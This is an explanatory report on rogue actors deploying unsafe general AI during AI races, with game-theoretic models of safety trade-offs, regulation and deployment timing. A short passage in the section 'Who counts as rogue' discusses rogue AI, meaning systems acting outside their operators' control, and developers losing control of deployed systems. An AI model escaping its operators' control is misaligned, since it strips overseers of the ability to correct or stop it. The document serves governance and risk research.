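# Unsafe Deployment of General AI by a Rogue Actor During an AI Race, and the Use of Roadmaps to Anticipate It

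## What a rogue actor in an AI race is, and where the worry began

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Several companies are trying to build it, and governments see advanced AI as a source of military and economic power. Researchers who study AI risk worry that this competition makes developers less careful. A developer that skips safety work may finish ahead of those that do it, and may then deploy a dangerous system. Developers that would otherwise have been careful may also skip safety work to keep up.

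### AGI, races and deployment

Shane Legg suggested the name AGI in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel, not knowing that an earlier author, Gubrud, had already used it, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026). Researchers still have no agreed test for AGI. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines it as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scores AI systems from 0 to 100 percent on cognitive tests like those psychologists give people. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that human thinking is not general in any meaningful way, so matching it proves little about generality. Because of this disagreement, competitors who promise to take special care "once someone reaches AGI" may dispute whether anyone has reached it.

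An AI race is a contest in which developers or states expect a large gain from reaching advanced AI before the others. This expectation is enough to start a race, even if the gain never comes. The first-mover advantage is the part of the gain that latecomers cannot get, and people disagree about its size. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, describe fairly ordinary commercial rewards, such as market share, the best staff and data, and a say in industry standards. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, expect a stronger advantage, because once AI systems can do AI research, the company with the best system can improve it fastest and keep extending its lead. A company that expects never to catch up will find another month of testing much harder to justify than one that expects only to lose some customers by coming second.

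That month is a safety cost, meaning time, money or capability that a developer gives up by taking precautions. Some precautions require giving up much less than others. Holden Karnofsky, who works at the AI developer Anthropic, argued in a July 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours (*Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*) that a company that chooses its precautions well can get large benefits for a very small "safety tax". If so, a race might do less damage than feared. But Karnofsky also said that a really low level of risk would require getting out of the race and making everyone follow the same rules.

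Deployment means putting a system to real use. It is external when the developer releases the system to outsiders, for instance as an app, a paid service or a model that anyone can download, and internal when only the developer's organisation uses it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) gives good reasons to doubt that internal deployment is harmless. Companies often run "helpful-only" versions of their models in-house, which comply with any request, while customers get a version with refusals and filters. An internal system may also have permission to change experimental code or to start training new models. A public release brings user reports, press coverage and independent research, but outsiders cannot see internal use unless the company chooses to disclose something.

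The first AGI will probably be used inside the company that built it. Stix and colleagues expect companies to deploy their most advanced systems internally first, and never to release some of them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set a goal of having an automated research intern by September 2026 and a full automated AI researcher by March 2028, and in September 2026 the company said it had the intern. The law does not yet fully cover internal use. Under the proposed US federal act that Kwon and Casper examined, regulators could enforce the rules only once a company released its system externally. California's and New York's laws mention internal use but do not define "extensively", the word that triggers coverage. A developer could therefore deploy an unsafe AGI internally, and outsiders might learn of it only from the consequences.

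### The Prague workshop and *Beyond MAD?*

In 2013, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published a mathematical model of an AI race. On 29 May 2017, the AI Roadmap Institute, an offshoot of the company GoodAI, held a small workshop in Prague. The participants asked how to keep research on general AI from becoming a race in which developers neglect safety to deploy faster. *Avoiding the Precipice* (Afanasjeva, Feyereisl and colleagues, 2017), their account of the workshop, includes diagrams of possible futures. It treats first-mover advantage as decisive, on the expectation that the first system's capabilities would grow exponentially. It also describes the temptations to skimp on safety and to defy agreements.

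It also warns that if people keep announcing that AGI is near and AGI keeps not arriving, developers, safety researchers and investors will trust each other less, and fewer of them will expect AGI soon. They may then misjudge the risk that a rogue actor deploys an unsafe system, since someone who thinks AGI is decades off has little reason to watch for anyone deploying it. This is a conjecture of a few sentences with no data behind it, but it is reasonable, and company leaders have since made many forecasts that could prove wrong. Stix and colleagues collected some in 2025: Anthropic's chief executive predicted AGI in 2026 or 2027, OpenAI's predicted it before 2029, and Google DeepMind predicted it by 2030.

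The workshop account lists the rogue actor next to companies and governments without defining it. *Beyond MAD?* (Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy, 2018) defines it as one of three groups racing to build AGI. (MAD is mutually assured destruction, the nuclear doctrine under which neither side dares attack because both would be destroyed.) States pursue AGI for strategic advantage over other states. Companies pursue it for commercial advantage, which will tempt some of them to compromise on safety. Rogue actors are individuals or groups with no national or corporate agenda, who might build AGI without thinking about safety or with malicious intent.

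They pictured the rogue actor as a hacker. They pointed to WannaCry, extortion software that caused chaos worldwide although its makers seem to have been poorly organised. They conceded that such people might lack the resources to build AGI, but thought it unwise to count on that. Lack of resources looks like a bigger obstacle today than it did in 2018. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) mentions talks between Microsoft and OpenAI about a computer costing $100 billion. A handful of hackers will not build AGI that way, but they might still copy someone else's.

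### Who counts as rogue

The definition in *Beyond MAD?* leaves out the actors that have the money to build AGI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) uses a similar definition, reserving "rogue actors" for terrorist groups and small pariah states and treating rival states as a separate threat. That is sensible if the aim is to keep AI chips away from terrorists, but it is too narrow for a race, because a large company in a hurry could do as much damage as a cult. A rogue actor is better understood as a company, state or group that deploys powerful AI without precautions its rivals think necessary, or in breach of an agreement, whether or not it intends harm.

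The most ordinary example is a competitor that cuts precautions to catch up. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes how developers that follow rigorous procedures move more slowly, which gives less scrupulous rivals an advantage. The race produces this kind of actor, since without rivals it would lose most of its reason to hurry.

A developer that breaks an agreement can be rogue even if its engineers are excellent and its tests thorough. Suppose several developers agree to stop training models above a certain size, and one continues in secret. It is rogue because the others held back because they trusted its promise, and they will be slower to believe the next one. Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy proposed a treaty on AGI and a watchdog with the power to freeze projects, but admitted that some players might not accept the rules.

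A group can also become dangerous by obtaining the weights of someone else's model, which are the numbers that training produces and that make up the working model. Hackers can steal them, an employee can leak them, or a company can publish them. Many of the developer's precautions then no longer apply, since anyone running a private copy can leave out the content filters and ignore the usage rules. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that if the model can help with AI research, a coordinated pause would also have to include everyone who obtains it.

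Some groups want to cause harm. Hendrycks and colleagues, in their 2023 overview, give the example of the cult Aum Shinrikyo, whose members released poison in the Tokyo subway in March 1995 to bring about the end of the world. They killed 13 people and seriously injured 5,800. Aum suggests that some malignant actors will not try to avoid harming themselves, although the Prague group had presumed that they all would. The threat of retaliation or the prospect of a general disaster would do little to deter such a group.

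One actor can fit several of these descriptions. For example, a state that steals a rival's model and rushes to deploy it in breach of a treaty fits three.

Rogue actors are people or organisations, whereas a rogue AI is an AI system that acts outside its operators' control. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* treats rogue AI as a new class of threat actor, which defence planners have neglected because they think about states and human groups. The two problems can occur together, as when a hasty company loses control of a system it deployed, but either can occur alone. A terrorist's AI may do exactly as it is told, and a careful developer that kept every promise may still lose control of its system. The problems also need different remedies, because better control over AI systems does not stop the terrorist and may even make the terrorist's tools more reliable.

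The definition is hard to apply to a leader that considers itself careful. A company at the front of the race might have a large safety team, a sincere fear of AGI, and a plan for three months of tests. If it learns that a rival is a few weeks behind, it might stop testing after one month and deploy, reasoning that the rival's system would be worse. The company is a rogue actor if its rivals think the two skipped months of tests were necessary, regardless of how careful it believes it is or how early it deploys. It is not one if every rival would have skipped the same tests, although the rest of the world is no safer in that case.

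This definition has a real weakness because its standard comes from the competitors, and a race can lower that standard until nobody counts as rogue. Competitors also have an interest in calling the leader reckless. In practice, a better standard is the precautions the company itself called necessary, in writing, before its rival got close.

Karnofsky's interview with 80,000 Hours shows how a company can end up in this position, though he does not defend cutting tests short. He would like the world to move more slowly, but he also thinks Anthropic should stay competitive because too many of the other players do not believe in the risks or do not mind them. He says those players would be delighted if Anthropic withdrew. Karnofsky is not neutral, since his wife co-founded Anthropic and the family has a large financial stake in it. His argument may still be correct, but any leader in the race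 can make it about any rival, and a leader that is wrong will feel just as responsible as one that is right.

### From competition to shared catastrophe

The worry depends on four claims: competition lowers precautions, one actor decides to deploy, the system it deploys is unsafe, and the harm spreads beyond that actor. Each claim could be true and the next one false. If each had an even chance of being true, given the ones before it, the probability of all four would be 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6 percent. These numbers are invented, only to show how quickly the probability falls as claims are added. The calculation also leaves out the malicious group, which would take no precautions even without competition.

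Grey and Segerie explain how competition lowers precautions. When one company gains an advantage by cutting its safety testing, the others cut theirs to keep up. All of them end up less safe than they wanted to be, with roughly the same competitive ranking as before. Competition does not have this effect everywhere, they note. Drug companies compete fiercely but rarely race to the bottom on safety, because regulators, courts and customers punish those that try. Karnofsky objects that a developer that never believed in the risks would not have taken the precautions anyway, so it would be a mistake to blame the race for its conduct.

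*One actor decides to deploy.* The actor may not notice the danger, or may deploy despite knowing about it. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of military leaders who see a 10 percent chance of losing control over their AI weapons if they deploy them, and a 99 percent chance of losing a war if they don't. These leaders may well deploy. When any of several developers can act alone, only one has to decide to act, so the action happens too often. This tendency is known as the unilateralist's curse.

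*The system is unsafe.* Skipping precautions makes an accident more likely, but the system may still turn out to be harmless. A developer that skips precautions once without an accident may wrongly conclude that they were unnecessary.

The fear is of a catastrophe that harms every competitor, whoever caused it. If a disaster hurt only the actor that caused it, self-interest would discourage much unsafe deployment even without regulation. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a state that loses control of its AI endangers all the others. A state that keeps control of a very powerful AI also threatens them, and they may sabotage the project before it gets that far. The reaction of frightened rivals could therefore spread harm even if the system worked as intended.

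The available kinds of evidence bear on different parts of this chain.

| Kind of evidence | What it can show | Where it runs out |
|---|---|---|
| Formal models | Under which conditions competition lowers precautions, and when deploying early pays | The modeller has to assume how dangerous the system is and how far the harm reaches |
| Experiments and war games | How people choose when a rival is close | Players risk little, and few of them run an AI company or a government |
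| The record of AI developers | Whether precautions really fell, and what companies deployed anyway | Outsiders see mostly external deployment |
| Cases from other technologies | How all four steps played out, including the spread of harm | The technologies differ from AI, and people remember the disasters best |
| Roadmaps | How the steps might connect, and which signs to look for along the way | A plausible sequence is no evidence that the sequence is likely |

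## Models of how much safety competing developers give up

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents a short mathematical model of the claim that competition lowers precautions. Each team decides once how careful to be, and then one team wins the race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) contrasts such one-time choices with races in which developers can speed up or pause along the way. The simpler kind of model still shows most clearly why a team that dreads a disaster would give up any safety.

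### Capability, safety and enmity

In the model, n teams compete to build the first AGI. Each has a capability c, which covers its skill, its money and whatever else makes it fast. Each also chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner deploys its system, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that harms every team equally. The losers' precautions don't affect this risk, because the losers deploy nothing.

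A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a working AGI, 1 − e if a rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here e is enmity, or how much worse a developer finds a rival's success than its own. A team with e = 0 does not care who wins, and one with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The winner's system works only with probability s, so a team's expected payoff is s if it wins and (1 − e) times the rival's s if it loses. Against an equally careful rival, a team therefore gains e × s by winning instead of losing.

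Each team's capability, c, is drawn at random from between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. Complete safety always lowers a team's score by one point, and that point matters less when µ is larger. If µ is 10, the teams usually differ by several points, and skimping on safety rarely changes which team wins. If µ is close to 0, the teams are nearly equal in capability, and the winner depends almost entirely on how much each team skimps.

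Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own choice. Teams might reach it without calculating it, if each cuts its safety a little, then a little more in response to the others, until no team wants to change again.

### What the teams know about one another

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. This sounds strange, but Armstrong and colleagues thought it close to the situation in 2013, when researchers knew their own budgets and had little idea how hard AI would be. All teams are then in the same position, choose the same s, and win with probability 1/n. Let one team lower its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and each extra win is worth e × s, so it gains esε/µ. Its own system also becomes more dangerous by ε, which matters only if the team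 wins, so it loses ε/n. In equilibrium the gain equals the loss:

es/µ = 1/n, and therefore s = µ/(en).

If this exceeds 1, the teams choose complete safety. With µ = 1 and e = 1, two teams choose a safety of 1/2 and five teams choose 1/5. Each of the five wins a fifth of the time, so its own precautions matter less often, but the temptation to get ahead is as strong as it is with two teams.

Now let each team know its own capability x but nobody else's. A weak team knows that it will win only if all the others are weaker still. It will rarely deploy anything, so it gives up little by being careless. Balancing gain against loss in the same way gives

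s = x/(en − e + 1), again with a maximum of 1.

For two teams with e = 1, each team sets its safety at half its capability. When µ = 1, the strongest possible team chooses a safety level of 1/2, as every team did in ignorance, and weaker teams choose less. The more capable team always wins, and its capability averages 2/3, so its safety averages 1/3 and the probability of disaster is 2/3. With n teams and any µ below en − e + 1, the probability of disaster is 1 − nµ/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)).

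When every team knows every capability, only the leader and the runner-up matter. Call the leader's lead Δ, and let s be the leader's safety. If the runner-up accepts defeat, it gets (1 − e)s. To win, it must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, and that is also roughly what winning would then be worth to it. It accepts defeat as long as

(1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ, which rearranges to s ≤ Δ/e.

The highest safety the leader can choose without being overtaken is therefore its lead divided by enmity. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, for example, the leader chooses a safety of 0.6. The runner-up then gets 0.3 by losing and could get no more than 0.3 by cutting its own safety enough to win, so it has no reason to try. If the leader had chosen 0.8, the runner-up would have got 0.4 by losing and almost 0.5 by winning, so it would have cut its safety to win.

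If enmity rises to 1, the runner-up gets nothing from the leader's success, so it will accept any win that leaves it some chance of a working system. The leader then has to lower its safety to 0.3, where the runner-up could overtake it only by dropping all precautions. The runner-up's hostility thus raises the probability of disaster from 40 to 70 percent, even though the leader is exactly as far ahead as before and the runner-up has deployed nothing.

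Averaged over all possible leads, the disaster probability under public information is 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) when µ is smaller than e. For larger µ one adds (µ − e)^(n+1)/(e(n + 1)µ^n), because leads longer than e allow no more than complete safety. With enmity at 1, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Range of capability (µ) | Teams (n) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
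|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1 | 5 | 4/5 | 5/6 | 5/6 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1/3 | 5/12 |
| 2 | 5 | 3/5 | 2/3 | 43/64 |

The comparisons between cells are more useful than the individual figures, which aren't reliable forecasts because no one has measured µ or e for any real race and an enmity of 1 is extreme. For example, two teams that take no risk at µ = 2 while ignorant of the standings run a risk of 5/12 once they learn them.

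Armstrong and colleagues call this the curse of too much information. Their explanation is clearest when capability matters a lot in the race. With private information, only weak teams take risks, so the winner will have taken risks only if every team is weak, which is unlikely. With public information, the top two teams only have to be close in capability for the winner to take risks. At µ = 10, with two teams and enmity 1, the formulas give a disaster probability of about 1.3 percent with private information and 9.7 percent with public information.

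The ranking of private and public information is sensitive to the model's parameters, however. With two teams, µ = 1 and enmity halved to 0.5, the risk is 5/9 when each team knows only its own capability and 5/12 when every team knows all the teams' capabilities. The risk is still lowest, at zero, when no team knows any team's capability, but a government could hardly bring that about. Under private information, adding teams can reduce the risk, because the winner of a larger field is less likely to have low capability. At µ = 5 and enmity 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 percent to 1.3 percent.

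In Armstrong and colleagues' model, competitors also have no chance to respond to what they learn. Fudenberg and Koh found in *Racing to Ruin* (2026) that good information can help competitors stop when they can see each other stop. Anyone deciding whether to publish indicators of AI progress has to weigh both effects.

### When luck decides part of the race

No team in the 2013 model closely resembles a rogue actor. If teams don't know their own or each other's capabilities, they all take the same precautions. If each team knows its own capability, the weakest teams take the fewest precautions but always lose. Any disaster is therefore caused by the most capable team, which cut its precautions to compete with the others. A reckless outsider can win only if luck partly determines who finishes first.

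*Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the 2013 model. Two states still choose their safety, but a higher score now only improves a state's odds of winning, by an amount that depends on the decisiveness of the race, m. A state that is 0.2 points ahead wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−0.2m)), which is 55 percent at m = 1, 73 percent at m = 5 and 88 percent at m = 10. As m grows without limit, the model approaches the 2013 one, in which the state with the higher score always wins.

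Luck affects the danger in two ways. It sometimes lets a weak and careless state win, which increases the danger. But it also makes cutting safety less useful for winning, so both states cut less. In most of the cases that Emery-Xu and colleagues examined, the second effect is larger, so a race that depends more on luck is safer. This result assumes that the laggard weighs the danger as carefully as everyone else does. A group that never believed in the danger would not become more careful because luck mattered more.

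The effect of information also depends on how much luck matters. When states learn each other's capabilities, some discover that they are far apart and feel less pressure to cut safety, while others discover that they are close and drop their precautions. This knowledge raises the overall risk in a decisive race but lowers it in a less decisive one. In a simulation with µ = 1.44 and enmity 0.9, private information was more dangerous when m was below about 6. The curse of too much information is therefore an argument for keeping capabilities secret only in races where a small lead nearly guarantees victory.

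Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the harm secrecy can do with the missile race of the 1950s. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959, and the United States hurried to catch up. In 1961 the United States learned that the Soviets had four, while it had forty. The example fits the model well, but the researchers chose their cases to illustrate it, and historical cases that fit a model with several adjustable parameters are easy to find.

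Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race's decisiveness to be low in early research, when nobody knows which approach will work, and high when the new technology is an iteration of an existing one. In 1939 and 1940, for example, estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942 the United States could forecast its remaining work quite accurately, and the project had become more secretive and more hurried. If AGI needs only a larger version of methods that companies already use, the race to build it is highly decisive and therefore more dangerous.

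### When regulation helps

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race of many rounds, in each of which a player develops AI safely or unsafely. Safe development costs extra and moves at speed 1, while unsafe development moves faster, for example at speed 1.5. Players earn a little in every round and a very large prize for finishing first, which they share if they finish together. An unsafe player may suffer a disaster that destroys everything it has earned. Players copy whoever is doing well instead of calculating an equilibrium, and Han and colleagues work out which strategy spreads through the population.

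In a short race, the prize is so much larger than the other payoffs that they can be ignored. Suppose the prize is worth 1 and a player that is always unsafe has a 60 percent chance of disaster. Two safe players split the prize and get 0.5 each. Two unsafe players also split it, but they finish 1.5 times as fast and avoid disaster only 40 percent of the time, so each gets 0.4 × 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.3 in the same amount of time. An unsafe player facing a safe one doesn't have to split the prize, so it gets 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6 and the safe player gets nothing. Each player is therefore better off being unsafe whatever the other does, and both end up with 0.3 when they could have had 0.5.

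This trap exists only for a certain range of risk. Write p for the chance of disaster and v for the speed of unsafe development. The players as a group do better by being safe when (1 − p)v is less than 1, which means p exceeds 1 − 1/v. At v = 1.5, that is a risk above 33 percent. But safe conduct spreads by itself only when it does better on average than unsafe conduct against a rival who is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. That requires p to exceed 1 − 1/(3v), or 78 percent. Between 33 and 78 percent, regulation that enforces safety makes the players better off. Above 78 percent, they are safe without it. Han and colleagues find that below 33 percent, regulation does harm by slowing progress that was worth the risk.

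The claim about harm deserves suspicion because Han and colleagues measure social welfare by the average earnings of the racers, which leaves out everyone else. In their main model, a disaster ruins only the player that caused it. They also checked a version in which the racers share the setback, and the results held, but that version still leaves out people outside the race. A 30 percent chance of disaster may be a reasonable risk for a company that stands to lose its own earnings, but it is absurd if the disaster kills bystanders. The threshold for regulation would then be far lower than 33 percent.

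The regulation in the model is also weak. An inspector may catch an unsafe player in any round, and the player then loses that round's earnings. In a short race this loss is small compared with the prize, and the two thresholds do not depend on the chance of getting caught. To change players' behavior, a penalty has to threaten the prize itself. In very long races the earnings from each round matter more than the distant prize, and safe players take over at levels of risk where unsafe players would win a short race. Han and colleagues also find cases where players would do better by being less cautious.

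In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues modelled races in which players do not all compete with each other. If every player has the same small number of competitors, hardly anything changes. If a few players compete with very many others and most with only a few, unsafe conduct becomes much rarer. They suggest that a regulator could concentrate on the well-connected minority and rely on other players to imitate it. All these players are simulated. Experiments with people are rarer, though *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) put human players into a version of the game.

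### How many competitors, and with what resources

Armstrong and colleagues take the number of teams as given. In *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, Naudé and Dimitri (2018) asked which teams would enter. They modelled the race as an all-pay contest, in which every entrant pays for its research but only the winner collects a prize. A team's chance of success rises with its own investment and falls with its rivals'. The model caps this chance, because some teams lack the technology to succeed however much they invest, and includes a difficulty term that lowers it even when there are no rivals. Teams maximise their chance of winning, as long as they do not expect to lose money.

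For illustration, suppose the prize is 1 and two teams have the same ceiling of 0.8 and the same difficulty of 0.4. A unit of research costs the strong team 0.5 and the weak team 0.8. The strong team can invest 0.8/0.5 − 0.4 = 1.2 units before it expects a loss, and the weak team only 0.8/0.8 − 0.4 = 0.6. If the strong team wants the best chance of winning, it invests all 1.2 units, and the weak team stays out because it cannot break even. If the strong team wanted profit instead, it would invest only 0.4 units when alone, and the weak team would enter.

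Naudé and Dimitri conclude that the number of serious competitors will stay small, perhaps half a dozen, and they take this as good for safety. Their model supports this only indirectly, since no team in it chooses a level of safety. They also propose taxing the winner at a rate that rises with the unfriendliness of its AGI, up to 100 percent. The threat of the tax might influence teams in advance, but collecting it from the owner of a hostile AGI would be harder.

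In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide scarce resources, such as computing power, between speed and safety. If the same total resources are spread over more firms, each firm puts a larger share into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a disaster. Beyond a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though each expects AGI to harm it more than benefit it.

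A simple case shows why this can be rational. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that success is worth 10 to the firm that builds AGI and nothing to the others, that a disaster costs every firm 20, and that the chance of disaster is 40 percent whoever builds it. Building AGI first is then worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, while letting a rival build it first is worth −0.4 × 20 = −8. Every firm would prefer that nobody built AGI, but would rather build it first than let a rival do so. Dziuda gave this reason to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she teaches: "Because other firms are racing." The 2013 model cannot represent this case because AGI in that model never leaves a firm worse off than if nobody had built it.

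Whether extra resources make AGI safer depends on the same critical number of firms. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also makes AGI safer if there are fewer firms than the critical number, because they spend part of the increase on precautions, but more dangerous if there are more. A cap on computing power could therefore make AGI more dangerous in a concentrated industry. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues see some merit in mergers and in a cautious public project. Armstrong and colleagues also favour merging teams, but neither group says much about what a single AGI company might do with its position.

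Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, also finds that more competitors make each one race harder, at least if adding labs does not by itself add danger. Gan holds safety effort fixed and lets the labs choose only their speed. In an illustrative scenario, three racing labs take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, and would take 69 months under a common rule. Gan adjusted the strength of the contest until the labs chose the 18-month pace, so only the 69-month figure is a result, and it depends on the other assumed numbers.

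Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues think that one careful firm can slow the others down if its commitment is credible. In Gan's main scenario, the rivals slow down only partly, and most of the benefit requires a rule that binds everyone.

### Unequal enmity

Real competitors differ in how much they dislike each other. Armstrong and colleagues mention in a footnote that enmity could vary between teams, but they don't pursue it. Under public information, the algebra is easy to extend. The runner-up's choice between winning and losing limits the leader's safety, so the e in Δ/e is the runner-up's enmity, and the leader's own enmity has no effect. A leader with a lead of 0.3, whether generous or spiteful, can have a safety of only 0.3 if the runner-up's enmity is 1, but can be completely safe if the runner-up's enmity is 0.3 or less.

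In the model, even a generous leader never steps aside, because at any given score it is safer than the runner-up by exactly its lead. It can always argue that the world is better off if it wins, which is Karnofsky's argument for staying competitive. The result changes if the leader can bind itself in advance to complete safety. The runner-up, with enmity 1, then has to cut its own safety only to just under 0.7 to win, and the probability of disaster is about 30 percent instead of 70. A leader that hardly minds losing would prefer this outcome, but it depends on the runner-up using all of that slack for precautions, which a rogue actor might not do.

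Competitors can also differ in how bad they think a disaster would be. Emery-Xu and colleagues suppose that autocratic governments mind disasters less than democratic ones do. In their model, an autocracy's carelessness also leads a democracy racing it to take fewer precautions than it would against another democracy. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of states deciding when to use a risky technology, supports the idea that moderate enmity restrains a laggard. In that model, the laggard doesn't use the technology unless it catches up with the leader. Assuming that competitors feel equal enmity is therefore probably a small mistake when all of them are fairly civil, and a large mistake when any of them is not.

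### More than one winner

Several companies might be able to sell AGI, just as several sell cars, and coming second would then be only a disappointment. In the 2013 model, this corresponds to low enmity, which makes teams safer, so the figures for maximum enmity (e = 1) would overstate the danger.

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, show how sharing the winnings could make developers more careful. Under a windfall clause, developers promise in advance to donate part of any enormous profits to good causes. Suppose that the winner gives away half, and that every team finds the donation 40 percent as bad as a disaster, on the same scale as enmity. An enmity of 1 then has the same effect as an enmity of 0.625, and a leader with a lead of 0.3 can raise its safety from 0.3 to 0.48. If the winner gave everything away, nobody would gain by cutting precautions,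 and all teams would choose complete safety. However, a company with AGI might not keep its promise, and Bova and colleagues concede that it might be powerful enough to disrupt the legal proceedings against it.

But more winners also mean more deployments, and the 2013 model counts the danger from only one deployment. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, the loser's tests can also cause disasters. When enmity is 1 and the winner and loser contribute equally to the danger, two ignorant teams choose a safety of 1/4 instead of 1/2. This is because half the benefit of each team's precautions now comes in races it loses, and a fully hostile team does not care about safety in those races. So the single-winner assumption overstates the prize and understates the number of possible sources of disaster. Which error is larger depends on how evenly competitors would share the gains.

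Gan describes a more drastic way to remove the contest, in which every lab immediately publishes all its capability findings. No lab can then get ahead, and all slow down to the pace that a common rule would set. This is compatible with the curse of too much information, because the teams in the 2013 model learn only how capable their rivals are. They do not receive their rivals' work, and a team can still edge ahead by skimping on safety. Gan admits that real releases come late, leave things out and reach foreign competitors.

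### Safety that pays for itself

In the 2013 model, each additional unit of safety slows a developer by the same amount. Many real precautions don't work this way. A developer that finds a dangerous fault early may save itself months of repairs. Customers also want reliable systems. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models firms that build products on another company's AI and bear costs when that AI is unsafe. These firms will pay more for safer AI, which gives the provider a financial return on safety, and competition among them generally leads the provider to invest more in it.

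The objection is right about much of what companies call safety. Customers pay to avoid harms that reach them, such as an assistant leaking their data. They have much less reason to pay for protection against a catastrophe that would hit everyone, and a company that deploys AGI only internally has no customers for it. Companies will take profitable precautions even in a race. The s in the model is best read as the remaining precautions, and it is hard to deny that these trade off against speed.

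A better criticism is of the assumption that safety and speed trade off linearly. If the first precautions slow development only slightly and the last ones slow it a lot, competitors should keep more of them than a linear trade-off implies. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite work by Trager and others that found this. The result fits Karnofsky's view that a well-chosen set of precautions is only a small burden, and it suggests that research into less burdensome precautions would make a race less dangerous even if nobody agreed to slow down.

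How far extra resources can make a developer safer without slowing it down depends on whether safety research itself takes time. In Gan's scenario, safety researchers need months to learn how to handle each new level of capability. If the race continues but every lab raises the share of its computing power devoted to safety from 5 to 25 percent, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to about 54 percent. Slowing down under a common rule lowers it to about 4 percent. The 75 percent is an assumption at the pessimistic end of Gan's range. But if safety knowledge does take time to build up, a developer cannot avoid the trade-off between safety and speed by devoting more resources to safety, because the precaution it most needs is delay.

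## Models of when competitors deploy and when they hold back

A developer will delay only if it is willing to let a rival go first or expects the rival to wait too. Fear of a disaster might persuade it to delay, as mutually assured destruction was meant to restrain the nuclear powers. If AGI worked the same way, competitors would become more careful as the possible disaster got worse, but game theorists disagree about whether they would.

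### Why a worse catastrophe might deter nobody

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the size of the catastrophe makes no difference to when competitors deploy. In Tan's model, two states are each ready to deploy AGI. The one that deploys first, the leader, pays a cost I. With probability π the system works and produces a value V, of which the other state, the follower, gets a share S. Otherwise a catastrophe costs each of them D. The leader's expected payoff is

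L = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I,

and the follower's is

F = SπV − (1 − π)D.

Both lines contain the same term for the catastrophe, (1 − π)D. A state deciding whether to lead or follow compares L with F, and the term cancels out. The state prefers to lead as soon as

V > I/((1 − 2S)π),

and D appears nowhere in this condition.

Suppose that deploying lowers a state's payoff by 1 and that the system is equally likely to work or to cause a catastrophe. If it works, the follower gets nothing. A catastrophe lowers each state's payoff by 10. Each state then wants to deploy first if AGI is worth more than 2. If AGI is worth 6, the leader's expected payoff is 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 10 − 1 = −3, and the follower's is −5. Both expect to lose, but the leader expects to lose 2 less. If a catastrophe instead lowers each payoff by 100, the expected payoffes are −48 and −50, so the difference is still 2.

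Deploying AGI makes sense in its own right only if L is above zero. In the example, this requires a value above 12 when the harm from a catastrophe is 10, and above 102 when the harm is 100. Tan calls the range between the lower threshold of 2 and this higher one the "suicide region", because states in it deploy even though they expect to lose by doing so. Raising the harm from 10 to 100 widens the region from 2–12 to 2–102.

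Nuclear deterrence differs from Tan's AGI race because a state that does not strike first can expect to survive. Its payoff from waiting is about zero, while its payoff from striking includes the harm of a war, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. In Tan's race, waiting protects nobody, because the rival deploys instead and its system is just as likely to fail.

A state that thinks its rival is less careful has more reason to hurry. Suppose it believes its own system has a 50 percent chance of working and its rival's has a 40 percent chance. Deploying first lowers the chance of catastrophe by 10 percentage points, which is worth a tenth of D. Tan calls this gain the "saviour premium". When D is 10, the premium is 1, which covers the cost of deployment, so the state would deploy even an AGI that was worth nothing to it. The premium grows with D, so in this version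 of the model states race faster when a catastrophe would be worse. Karnofsky's case for staying competitive has the same structure, and it should be most persuasive to the developers who fear AGI most.

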